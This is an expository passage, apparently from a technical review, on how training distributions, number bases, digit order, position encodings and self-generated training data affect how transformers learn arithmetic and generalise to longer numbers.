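A model needs easy examples again when it has to find the intermediate steps itself. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own steps and receives a reward that may depend only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a small transformer on a task with two separate chains of $n$ points. The model starts at some point and writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It gets a reward of 1 if it ends on the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise. An example is easy if the starting point is close to the end of its chain.

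At first the model moves partly at random, with a slight preference for going forward along its chain. Eventually it makes a long jump, a step that changes its distance from the end by two or more. After that, by symmetry, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it started far away, it will almost certainly make such a jump before it arrives, so its reward is close to random and has almost nothing to do with the quality of its steps. If it started close to the end, it has a fair chance of arriving without a jump, in which case forward steps do raise the reward. As with uniform terms in a modular sum, the hard examples alone contain no usable signal about a single step.

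Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two theorems about this. If a fixed share of the training examples starts within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward almost every time, and the training time grows roughly with $n^2$. The model also succeeds from starting points much further from the end than those in training. If every example starts further from the end than some fixed fraction of the chain, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a training time exponential in $n$. The proofs cover a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, and the first theorem also assumes that training includes no examples of intermediate difficulty. In experiments with one-layer transformers on the same task, learning also succeeded when training included such examples.

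They also tested the idea on arithmetic, using systems of equations in which the value of one variable depends on others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with about three billion parameters, and tested it only on problems of complexity 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning a problem takes. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, while an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2% and a mixture that stopped at 10 gave 91.6%. In a model trained from the start on worked solutions to easier equations, mixing raised accuracy on problems of complexity 20 from 43% to 85%.

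Simple problems do more than add variety to the training set. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of complexity levels, the same share of the hardest problems and the same amount of training. Models trained on the sets that included simple problems did substantially better on the hard test. Training only on very simple problems failed too, so the model needed some harder examples to apply the method to hard problems.

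## The case that number format and network design matter more

In the experiments on greatest common divisors and modular sums, a new sampling rule made training succeed where it had failed, with the same network and number format. Changing how numbers are written or how the network is built can also determine whether training works, even when the sampling rule stays the same.

The argument for putting format first is that a sampling rule only changes how often the network sees each problem, while the format determines how much of the input each digit of the answer depends on. Checking whether a number is even takes only the last digit in base 10 but every digit in base 3, where a number is even exactly when its digits add up to an even number, and no choice of training problems changes that. Similarly, the design of the network makes some functions easier to learn than others.

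### Long Collatz steps in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan trained one network for each number base from 2 to 57 to compute the long Collatz step, a run of $(3n+1)/2$ steps followed by a run of halvings. All 56 networks had the same design and learned from about 300 million odd numbers drawn uniformly up to $10^{12}$. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It ranged from about 82% to 99.7% across even bases and from 25% to 89% across odd bases.

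To see why, let $k$ be the number of times the first step repeats and $k'$ the number of halvings. The answer is then

$$\frac{\left(\tfrac32\right)^k (n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For $n = 7$, $k$ is 3 and $k'$ is 1, so the result is 13. After finding $k$ and $k'$, the network only has to apply one formula. The last $k+k'+1$ binary digits of $n$ determine both values, and each pair $(k,k')$ occurs for one in every $2^{k+k'}$ odd numbers.

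The networks learned one pair at a time, in nearly the same order whatever the base. They got almost every input right for the pairs they had learned and less than 1% for the others, so their accuracy sits at a few fixed levels:

| Pairs $(k,k')$ learned | Share of inputs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 25% | 24.8% in base 3 |
| also (2,1) | 37.5% | 37.3% in base 11 |
| also (1,2) and (3,1) | 56.3% | 55.9% in base 19 |
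| also (1,3), (2,2) and (4,1) | 71.9% | 71.4% in base 27 |

Because 24 is a multiple of 8, the last digit of a number in base 24 determines its last three binary digits, and the last two digits determine its last six. In an odd base, every binary digit depends on all of the number's digits in that base, through a weighted sum modulo a power of 2. Networks fail to learn long modular sums when the terms are drawn uniformly.

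Odd-base networks still learn some of these binary endings, and Charton and Narayanan cannot explain how. They tested whether networks might first convert the input to binary. After training on 700 million integers, networks could convert base 4 into bases 2, 8 and 32, and base 12 into base 24, but accuracy on almost every other conversion stayed below 0.2%.

The required output also matters. When Charton and Narayanan asked for only $k$ and $k'$, which removes all the arithmetic, every odd-base network got stuck at 25% accuracy by always answering 1 and 1, an easy answer that the full task doesn't offer. It gets at least one of the two numbers right three times in four, so they suspect that small changes to the weights hardly improve the loss.

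The gap between odd and even bases is more reliable than the exact accuracy for an odd base. The paper lists base 7 at 70% in one table and 37% in another.

### How many integers a base requires

Those networks had far more data than they could memorise. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, studied the opposite situation, training on a fixed list of integers to find how long the list has to be. Her networks computed a single Collatz step, $n/2$ for an even number and $3n+1$ for an odd one. She drew each list uniformly from the integers up to 200,000, trained for 30,000 steps and tested on 5,000 integers not on the list.

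In bases 6 and 8, where she followed training most closely, the networks fitted their training lists within 1,500 steps. Networks trained on enough different integers also solved unseen ones at about that time. With fewer training integers, accuracy on unseen ones rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps, a delay known as grokking. In earlier base 8 runs with integers up to 10,000, a network trained on a list of 5,000 integers took 4,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 took 30,000 steps.

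How many integers count as enough depends on the base, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez traced this to carries. To compute $3n+1$ from the right, each digit $d$ receives a carry $c$ of 0, 1 or 2, and passes on

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3d+c}{b} \right\rfloor$$

in base $b$. Take the digit 4 in base 6. The sum $3d+c$ is 12, 13 or 14, so the digit passes on 2 whatever it receives. The digit 5 in base 8 gives 15, 16 or 17 and passes on 1, 2 or 2. A run of such digits in base 8 can carry a change in the last digit all the way to the front of the answer, whereas in base 6 it reaches only the next digit. The outgoing carry ignores the incoming one for every digit exactly when 3 divides the base. Halving causes no such trouble, since in any even base each digit of $n/2$ depends on only two neighbouring digits of $n$.

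She wrote down her predictions before training, along with those of a rival explanation, that bases with shorter inputs need less data. The two disagree about base 6, which takes seven digits to write 200,000, compared with six in base 8. She later repeated the experiment with $5n+1$, where the carries are local if 5 divides the base, and with division by 3, where the same holds for the remainders that long division passes along. The table gives the number of different integers needed for 90% accuracy, averaged over two runs and rounded:

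| Base | $3n+1$ | $5n+1$ | Division by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,330 | – | – |
| 6 | 410 | 9,990 | 430 |
| 8 | 6,230 | 10,770 | 2,780 |
| 10 | – | 470 | 3,280 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 7,910 | 500 |
| 16 | 5,460 | 7,560 | 3,390 |
| 20 | – | 1,990 | 3,630 |
| 24 | 2,030 | – | – |

Base 6 is the easiest base for $3n+1$ but one of the hardest for $5n+1$, so how easy a base is depends on the problem. The choice of base also mattered more than the size of the network. Going from 2.8 million to 44 million parameters roughly halved the number of integers needed in base 6 and cut it by about 40% in base 8, while switching from base 8 to base 6 cut it by a factor of 9 to 15 at every network size.

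Carries don't explain everything in the table. Bases 6, 12 and 24 all have local carries for $3n+1$, yet base 24 needs five times as many integers as base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed that the requirement grows with the number of different digits, since a short training list has to cover more digit patterns in a larger base, but she had not predicted this. For $3n+1$, every base reached at least 99.9% accuracy once the list was long enough, so the base mainly affected how much data the network needed. In the long Collatz step, by contrast, some bases stay inaccurate even after hundreds of millions of examples.

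What a network learns during the long delay can substitute for additional training data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took a base 8 network that had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 integers, froze the part that processes the input and trained a new part to produce the answers, again on 1,000 integers. The resulting network reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% when the frozen part had random weights and 37% when the whole network trained from scratch. With 50,000 integers, the frozen part with random weights worked as well as the trained one.

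### Writing the last digit of a sum first

Reversing the digits of the answer is a less drastic change than using a new base. Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer with 10.6 million parameters on sums of numbers with up to three digits. For 128 + 367, the network writes 495 in the plain format and 594 in the reversed format, starting with the ones digit.

The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both operands. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, but 499 + 501 is 1000. A network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. If it writes from right to left, each digit depends only on the two operand digits in that column and a carry of 0 or 1. The network can work out that carry from the previous column, which produced a carry exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of its two operand digits.

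In the plain format, accuracy levelled off a little above 85% and was 87.2% with 10,000 examples. In the reversed format, it rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, most steeply near 2,500, and was 99.97% with 10,000. The paper reports perfect accuracy for the reversed format at about 2,500 examples in one place and at more than 4,000 in another.

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation for the sharp rise. A table of all sums $i + j$ is a matrix of rank 2, so a few of its entries determine the rest. Known algorithms can fill in such a table, and their success also jumps once they have enough entries. For two-digit addition, the jump came at about 1,500 examples for both the algorithm and the network. The match is suggestive, but the network can't be doing the same thing. Such an algorithm cannot recover a row with no known entries, while the network correctly added numbers that never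 appeared in training.

Writing out intermediate steps further reduced the number of examples the network needed. It reached perfect accuracy with 2,000 examples when the training answers included the digit sum and carry for each column, and with 1,000 when they explained each step more fully. These answers are much longer, so fewer examples does not necessarily mean less text. The choice of steps also matters. For subtraction, working column by column and correcting a negative result at the end worked considerably better than first deciding which operand is larger. Most errors with the second method came from that decision.

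The same study also varied how the training sums were sampled. Networks trained on uniformly drawn sums did relatively poorly even on two-digit addition, presumably because so few of the training problems were that short. Balancing the training set by operand length or by number of carries improved accuracy in all cases. Lee and colleagues then used sets balanced in both ways as the default for their other addition experiments, including the comparison of formats. Accuracy with the plain format therefore levelled off even with balanced data, and balancing could not make up for writing the answer in the wrong order. Because the format comparison used only balanced sets, it doesn't show how much balancing still helps once the answer is reversed. The two-digit sums in the matrix comparison were drawn uniformly, and the network learned those almost perfectly too.

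### Networks with exact arithmetic built in

Another approach feeds each operand to the network as a single quantity instead of a series of digits. Ordinary networks handle such inputs badly outside their training range. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, trained small networks just to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5. On numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, networks with strongly curved internal functions did barely better than always answering 0.

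Their remedy, the neural accumulator, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and pushes every weight towards −1, 0 or 1:

$$y = \sum_i W_i x_i, \qquad W_i = \tanh(\hat W_i)\,\sigma(\hat M_i).$$

Each weight is the product $\tanh(\hat W_i)\,\sigma(\hat M_i)$, and training adjusts $\hat W_i$ and $\hat M_i$. The function $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1 and $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and both flatten out near those limits, so the weight tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 adds an input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. When both weights are exactly 1, the output is $x_1 + x_2$ for any two numbers, however large, because the formula does not depend on the training range.

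For multiplication, Trask and colleagues apply the same kind of sum to logarithms, and a learned gate chooses between the two results. They call this combination a neural arithmetic logic unit. In a test with 100 inputs, the unit had to find two groups of inputs, add up each group and combine the totals. On numbers beyond the training range, it multiplied with almost no error, while the best standard network still had about 5% of an untrained network's error. For addition, a plain weighted sum with unconstrained weights extrapolated just as well.

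A unit also helps less inside a larger network. Trask and colleagues trained an agent to arrive at a location at a given time between 5 and 12. The agent succeeded for times up to 19 with the accumulator, compared with 13 without it, but never arrived when the time was above 20. They suspect that the rest of the network still represented the numbers in its own way.

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, simplified the design. They let the weights vary freely, cut them off at the ends of the allowed interval and added a penalty for values that are not whole numbers. Their multiplication unit computes

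$$z = \prod_i \left(W_i x_i + 1 - W_i\right), \qquad 0 \le W_i \le 1,$$

so a weight of 1 multiplies by $x_i$ and a weight of 0 multiplies by 1. It avoids logarithms and therefore keeps track of signs, but it cannot divide.

An exact solution exists for every range, but training has to find it, and the error from nearly correct weights may become obvious only on large numbers. In a sum, a weight of 0.999 instead of 1 gives an error of 0.002 on an input of 2 and an error of 1,000 on an input of a million. Madsen and Johansen therefore counted a run as a success only if its error outside the training range was below that of weights off by 0.00001. They trained each design 100 times on the function $(x_1+x_2)(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$. The multiplication unit succeeded in 94% of runs, the arithmetic logic unit of Trask and colleagues in 26%, and the multiplying half of that logic unit alone in 13%.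 On a task with 100 inputs, for which the standard set-up trains on numbers from 1 to 2 and tests on numbers from 2 to 6, the multiplying half succeeded in 31% of runs.

Whether training gets there depends on which numbers it uses, and the formulas show why. The effect of a weight on the multiplication unit's output is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial W_i} = (x_i - 1)\prod_{j\ne i}\left(W_j x_j + 1 - W_j\right).$$

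If an input is always 1, its weight has no effect on the output, so training cannot learn it. Switching a weight from 0 to 1 changes the output by 10% to 20% for inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, but multiplies it by 10 to 20 for inputs between 10 and 20.

The unit based on logarithms has trouble with negative inputs and inputs close to zero. It takes the absolute value of each input, so it turns −2 times 3 into 6. *Neural Power Units* (2020) makes this point and reports that an improved version of the unit did only slightly better in one of the paper's experiments. When an input is close to zero, even a slightly negative weight makes the unit divide by a tiny number, and Madsen and Johansen show that the output can then become extremely large.

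Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, list robustness across training ranges among the problems that still need work. They also found that papers had run the standard experiment with different settings, which makes published success rates hard to compare, so they built a common benchmark. Even when a network is designed so that it can represent a solution that is correct for all numbers, whether training finds that solution depends on the training distribution.

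### When the same sampling rule helps one format and ruins another

Charton and Narayanan also changed the sampling rule in all their bases. Long runs of the first Collatz step are rare under uniform sampling, since each extra repetition halves the frequency. They drew the number of repetitions $k$ from 1 to 16, either with equal probability or with probability proportional to $1/k$, and then drew a random $n$ with that $k$. The test stayed uniform in $n$. These are some of the accuracies:

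| Base | Uniform $n$ | Equal share for each $k$ | Share proportional to $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 49.3% | 87.2% |
| 9 | 82.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Accuracy fell to about 1% or less in every odd base under both new rules. Charton and Narayanan conclude that changing the distribution makes results worse or at best leaves them unchanged. This is true of the odd bases but not of all the even ones, since the $1/k$ rule gave higher accuracy in 12 of the 28, though often by less than a percentage point.

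The odd bases probably fail because their networks cannot yet tell the different values of $k$ apart. Under uniform sampling, a quarter of all inputs have $k = k' = 1$ and share one formula, so a network that applies it everywhere gets a quarter of the answers right and can improve from there. When each $k$ has an equal share, only 3% of inputs follow that formula. In base 24, the last digits separate most of the cases, so the network doesn't need one case to dominate. Base 10 networks have a similar problem with greatest common divisors when all outcomes are equally common. The explanation is less convincing for the $1/k$ rule, under which 15% of inputs still follow the common formula, twice as many as follow any other.

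Lee and colleagues found that reversing the digits of the answer usually helped networks learn addition. But when the training set had no sums with a 5 in the units place, the network trained on reversed answers scored 66% on those sums, below the plain network's 76.7%. When the 5 was missing from the tens place instead, the reversed network was ahead, at 94.2% against 78.5%. Which format scores higher can therefore depend on which digits the training set covers, just as a sampling rule can help in one base and hurt in another.

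## Reaching numbers longer than any in training

A sampling rule can change how often long numbers appear in training, but only up to its maximum length. If a network is trained on operands of up to six digits, its training data contains no seven-digit problems, and reweighting the training loss can't add any. To solve such problems, the network has to apply what it learned from shorter numbers. Jelassi and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the operation and on how the network represents positions.

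### Addition beyond five digits

They trained networks on sums of numbers with up to five digits. Some were ordinary transformers, and others were universal transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Each design came in a smaller and a larger size, and every network scored 100% on five-digit sums. These are the percentages of longer sums they got right, averaged over three runs:

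| Network | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding, best result | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative encoding, ordinary, smaller | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative encoding, ordinary, larger | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative encoding, universal, smaller | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Relative encoding, universal, larger | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

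The relative rows show the better of two variants. With the other variant, accuracy on 15 digits ranged from 0% to 88%. A network with a relative encoding can therefore handle numbers three times as long as those it trained on, but it does not always do so. Using a larger network improved results for one design and worsened them for the other.

With an absolute encoding, a 7 in the third place looks different to the network from a 7 in the sixth, so the network has to learn addition separately for each place, and the sixth place was always blank in training. With a relative encoding, the network can use one rule for every column, because the padding keeps the two digits of a column the same distance apart. The learning curves fit this explanation, since networks with relative encodings learned all the middle digits of the answer at the same time, while those with absolute encodings learned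 each place separately.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether carrying was the obstacle by training networks on addition without carries, where 99 and 45 give 34. Networks with absolute position encodings still failed, with 5% accuracy on six digits, while those with relative encodings scored 78% on 20 digits. In long answers, the networks with absolute encodings almost always got the leftmost five digits right, and these were the positions they had been trained on.

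Sums modulo 100 are harder to explain. Networks with absolute encodings scored 73% on ten-digit operands and 21% on 20-digit ones. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that changes in the length of the answer cause much of the difficulty with longer numbers, since a remainder modulo 100 never has more than two digits. But their format pads numbers on the right, so the last two digits of a ten-digit number are in positions that held only blanks in training. A network that had learned each position separately should not have been able to use those digits.

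### What a network computes past its trained length

*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* avoids this complication by padding with zeros on the left, so that the units digit always has the same place. It argues that a network with absolute encodings, trained to convergence on $n$-digit sums, ignores every digit beyond the $n$th and computes

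$$(a \bmod 10^n) + (b \bmod 10^n).$$

After training on four digits, it would answer 91,234 + 15,678 with 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912.

For sums modulo $p$, this predicts how often the network is right by accident. Ignoring the leading digits changes the sum by $10^n k$, where $k$ is the sum of the two ignored parts. The answer is still correct if $p$ divides $10^n k$, which happens exactly when $k$ is a multiple of

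$$p' = \frac{p}{\gcd(p, 10^n)}.$$

For long operands, that happens about one time in $p'$. With $n = 4$ and $p = 100$, $p'$ is 1, so every answer should be right, and the trained network scored 100% on operands of up to nine digits. With $p = 150$, $p'$ is 3, and the network scored 32% to 34%. With $p = 201$, $p'$ is 201. Two six-digit operands lose two digits each, so $k$ is at most 198 and cannot be a multiple of 201. The measured accuracy was 0.0% on six digits and 0.5%, or about one in 201, on seven.

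The paper's account of relative encodings is less successful. It treats the network as working out each digit of a sum from the nearest $n$ columns. This fails only when a carry comes from further away, which requires $n-1$ columns in a row whose digits add up to 9 and has a probability below $1/10^{n-1}$. Even if this probability applied separately to each digit of a 20-digit answer, a network trained on five digits should get more than 99.8% of sums right. The best 20-digit accuracy that Jelassi and colleagues report, from a mid-sized universal transformer, is 57%. The paper's theorem assumes unlimited training, and the paper relies on other groups' experiments for addition with relative encodings, so it does not explain why accuracy falls between 15 and 20 digits.

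### Multiplication and priming

Relative encodings mostly failed to extend multiplication past the trained length. Jelassi and colleagues trained universal transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. With three-digit multipliers, all three position encodings gave at least 98.9% accuracy on five-digit operands and 0% on six-digit ones. With one- or two-digit multipliers, the best accuracy was 17% on six-digit operands and 0% on seven-digit ones.

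*Principled Understanding* attributes such failures to a lack of translation invariance, meaning that shifting the digits of a problem does not simply shift the answer. This explanation works when both operands grow, but not when the second stays at three digits, because shifting the first operand then does shift the answer. For example, 1,230 × 456 is ten times 123 × 456. A likelier explanation for that case is that the network must use all three digits of the second operand to compute each column of the answer, and the distance from those digits to the column changes as the network moves along the first operand. A 35-digit first operand therefore involves distances that never mattered in training.

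The usual remedy is to fine-tune the network on long problems after its initial training. A network that could already multiply short numbers needed about 1,000 examples with a 35-digit operand to learn to multiply long ones, and it forgot how to multiply short ones in the process. Jelassi and colleagues then tried priming, which puts a few long problems into the training set from the start. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples were long, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both short and long problems. It learned the short problems after training on a few hundred thousand examples and the long ones after about 7.5 million, of which 75,000 were long.

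Priming did not work with fewer than 25 long examples. Above that, accuracy rose as more were added. To reach 90% accuracy on 35-digit numbers, a training set of 1,000 needed 30 long examples, one of 10,000 needed 70 and one of 100,000 needed 100, so the required share fell from 3% to 0.1%. Shorter targets needed fewer long examples, and about 10 were enough for six digits. Priming also reached 95% accuracy with absolute encodings, but the long examples had to make up 10% of the training set.

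The figure of 50 priming examples may be misleading. Jelassi and colleagues describe these examples as fixed, but they also state that in all their training procedures only the first operand comes from a fixed list, while the program draws the second again each time. If this applies to priming, the network trained on 50 different long numbers, each multiplied by many second operands, which would amount to almost 39,000 different long products in 75,000 draws. The comparison with fine-tuning still holds, because the same procedure would apply to the 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

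### Whether priming counts as generalisation

A primed network learns only the lengths it was primed for. Priming with 35-digit operands gave correct answers on 35 digits but on no other length beyond five. Priming on even lengths did not teach the network odd ones, even though every odd length beyond six lies between two primed lengths. A person who can multiply 20-digit and 22-digit numbers can also multiply 21-digit numbers. The network's failure to do so suggests that it learned each length as a separate task, from a small number of examples.

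Jelassi and colleagues spread 500 priming examples, a tenth of the training set, over all lengths from 6 to 35, and the network got more than 95% right at every length. Spreading the smaller number of examples in the same way mostly failed to produce a network that could handle 35 digits, though mixing 34 and 35 digits worked better than using 35 alone. Padding on the right may be one reason that learning one length doesn't carry over to others. It puts the units digit of the answer in a different place for each length, so the network has to learn a new arrangement each time.

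Jelassi and colleagues defend priming by saying that 500 examples alone would be far from enough to teach multiplication of numbers with 6 to 35 digits. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a network on only the long examples. The fine-tuning result is indirect evidence. Even a network that could already multiply short numbers needed 1,000 long examples when it was no longer trained on short ones, whereas 50 were enough when short problems were in the same training set. The short problems must therefore help networks learn the long ones. This may be partly because primed networks learned several digits together, while networks without priming learned even short multiplication one digit at a time.

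Similarly, in Charton and Kempe's two-set training, a small, often repeated set helped only when each batch mixed it with other examples. Both results concern how efficiently a network learns from its training examples. Priming puts the long test numbers inside the range of the training distribution, so success on them is not length generalisation.

### Giving matching digits the same position

Other researchers have changed the network so that it doesn't need long training examples. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives digits with the same place value the same position number, so the network doesn't have to work out which digits to add. In 653 + 049, the hundreds digits might get position 6, the tens digits 7 and the units digits 8. The digits of the answer, which the network writes in reverse, are numbered the same way.

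The position numbering starts at a random point for each training problem. A three-digit sum may use positions 6 to 8 one time and 150 to 152 the next, so the network trains on every position, including the high ones that ordinary absolute encodings leave untrained because no training number is long enough to reach them. The highest position number, which the experimenter sets beforehand, still limits how long the test numbers can be.

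After training on sums of up to 30 digits, with every length equally common, one-layer networks with coupled positions added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%. Deeper networks did no better, and those with six layers did slightly worse, perhaps because their extra capacity lets them learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. Networks trained on the same mix of lengths but with no position encoding, or with ordinary absolute encodings that also started at random points, did not get far past 30 digits. Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer network with coupled positions can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its internal vectors.

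*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* uses a similar numbering. Its networks solved 100-digit addition problems after training on up to 20 digits, according to *Principled Understanding*.

### More operands and longer products

Coupled positions alone do not help with longer lists of operands. To find the units digit of a sum of 30 numbers, the network has to combine 30 digits at once, more than it ever did in training. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* therefore has the network write running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its digits reversed, so every step adds only one operand to the previous total. Each token gets two position numbers, one for the digit's place value and one for the operand it belongs to.

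The networks trained on sums of 2 to 10 operands with 1 to 10 digits each. Without running totals, they failed beyond these ranges with every position encoding. With running totals and an encoding other than coupled positions, they could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits. Combining running totals with coupled positions extended this to 30 numbers of 30 digits. A two-layer network had a median accuracy of at least 90% for every combination of length and count up to that size, while the paper's standard six-layer network went as low as 67.8%. An answer for 30 numbers of 30 digits has 1,023 tokens, all of which must be right. If errors were independent, 67.8% accuracy would mean about one wrong token in 2,600.

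For multiplication, the network first writes the product of the first operand with each digit of the second, then adds these products. Each token has three position numbers. Trained on operands of up to ten digits, the network multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of at least 78%. Without the written steps, it did not perform well with any of the position encodings, even on the trained lengths.

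In these experiments, network design and number format make it possible to handle longer numbers where the training data could not. But the designer must already know how to solve the task, including which digits belong together and which intermediate results are useful. This is the main limitation reported in the paper, since many tasks have no structure that anyone could write into the position numbers.

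### How much depends on the random seed

Some networks reach much longer numbers than others even when all of them get the same kind of training data. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks on sums of up to 40 digits. They placed a marker before each digit to show which digits match, so that 42 + 39 becomes a4b2 + a3b9. Their best position encoding was FIRE, a relative encoding that learns how much distance should matter, which they combined with randomly spaced position numbers.

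Ten such networks differed only in their random starting weights. All ten had almost no training loss after 10,000 steps and made no errors within the trained range, yet their accuracy on 100-digit sums ranged from almost zero to more than 98%. A further test with three sets of starting weights and five orders of the training data found that both affected accuracy, although some starting weights did well with any order. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training. Neither larger networks nor standard methods against overfitting removed the variation. A network with five million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, which was higher than the accuracy of a network with 268 million.

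Part of this spread arises because an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The sum of two 100-digit numbers has up to 101 digits, so a network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, solves about 90% of such sums. At 99% per digit it solves 36%, and at 95% fewer than 1%. After excluding two runs that failed almost completely, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Most of their networks had therefore learned something close to a general method but did not carry it out reliably.

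The longest numbers in training have a large effect on how far a network gets. The table compares these networks with those using coupled positions:

| Longest training numbers | Markers and FIRE | Coupled positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |
| 160 digits | – | 500 |

The tests stopped at 100 digits in the middle column and, except in the last row, at 200 in the right-hand column. The amount of data does not explain the pattern in the middle column, because the networks trained on up to ten digits had 120 million examples and those trained on up to 40 had only 30 million. Training on longer numbers seems to make it harder for a network to fit the training examples with a rule that works only for short ones.

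The right-hand column counts a length as reached when median accuracy, usually over eight runs, is above 95%, so coupled positions also look more reliable. Both columns still depend on long problems with known answers. Finding the best of ten networks requires testing them on long sums. Similarly, when Cho and colleagues compared training lengths up to 40 digits, they kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, although they didn't train any network on those sums.

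Zhou and colleagues did well with what they call naive random sampling, but their program uses the balanced sampling that Nogueira and colleagues proposed, which makes every length equally common. Zhou and colleagues suggest that elaborate sampling may be unnecessary, but their results do not show that the sampling rule can be ignored.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained networks on ordinary sums of up to 16 digits and on related tasks, such as adding without carries, of up to 32 digits, to extend addition to longer numbers. Some networks correctly added numbers of 17 to 32 digits, but the results differed widely over five runs on identical data. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy stayed low in all five runs. As with priming, the networks succeeded only at lengths that appeared somewhere in the training data, though here no example showed ordinary addition at those lengths.

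More training may help, at least in some designs. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training is associated with lower training loss and better length generalisation, for addition and multiplication in binary and decimal. For the networks of Zhou and colleagues, low training loss did not predict success on long sums, because even the networks that failed on them had almost no training loss.

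### Training on the network's own answers

A network that has just learned 16-digit addition can often add 17-digit numbers too, though not perfectly. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, use this ability to make new training data. They first train a standard transformer with 14 million parameters and no position encoding on two million correctly solved sums of up to 16 digits. They then have the network answer 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and add its answers, right or wrong, to the training set. After 1,500 more training steps, they have it answer 18-digit problems, and they repeat the process with longer numbers. Half of the training examples in each round come from the newest batch, and the rest come from earlier ones.

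With both operands and answers written in reverse, this procedure led to nearly perfect addition of 100-digit numbers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call it an automated form of priming, but in priming a program supplies the correct answers to the long problems. Here the experimenter supplies only the longer questions and decides when to move on, so all the network's information about the answers to 100-digit sums comes originally from sums of at most 16 digits.

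However, errors can build up when the network trains on its own wrong answers. Mistakes on 17-digit sums lead to more mistakes on 18-digit sums, and so on until accuracy collapses. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It happened when a network that started with ten-digit training wrote sums in the usual order. Most mistakes had missing digits, so the researchers discarded answers that were noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

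Multiplication needed more checking. The networks began with products of up to five by five digits, with the intermediate steps written out, and each round lengthened one operand by one digit. Without a filter, they got only 13.7% of six-by-six products right after seven rounds. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues then trained five networks with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. For five-by-six products, a single network was right 31% of the time on average, while the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Voting helps because networks trained with different seeds seldom agree on the same wrong answer. With both voting and the length filter, the networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on nine-by-nine products after 31 rounds.

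A faster schedule reached ten by ten digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. It chose the next lengths by checking where the network was already more than 99% accurate, which requires correct answers to the longer problems. The method is meant to work without those answers, as the slower schedule does.

To find out how many errors the process tolerates, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues added wrong answers to the training data for reversed addition. The network kept improving as long as the share of wrong answers stayed below a certain limit, which was higher in round 20 than in round 5. Answers with dropped digits or digits off by one did more damage than random numbers, probably because they resemble a rule that the network could learn. The network also memorised its own mistakes and became less accurate on those problems from round to round, but it still got most other problems right.

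This is some of the best evidence that training data can extend a standard network well past its original range. But the data have to change as the network improves, and each increase in length has to be small enough that the network already gets most of the new answers right. Multiplication without written steps doesn't meet this condition, because a network trained on five-digit operands gets too few products of longer operands right to learn from its own answers.

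### Exact results for nested expressions

Without long examples in training, the networks in these experiments added numbers of up to 500 digits and, where both operands grew, multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers. These results don't guarantee correct answers on longer numbers. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) prove that their small transformer can evaluate logical expressions with any number of layers of nested brackets. The network counts opening and closing brackets to find the innermost parts, replaces each with its value and repeats the process on the result. In ((2 + 3) + (1 + 4)), it would work out both inner sums in the first pass and the outer sum in the second.

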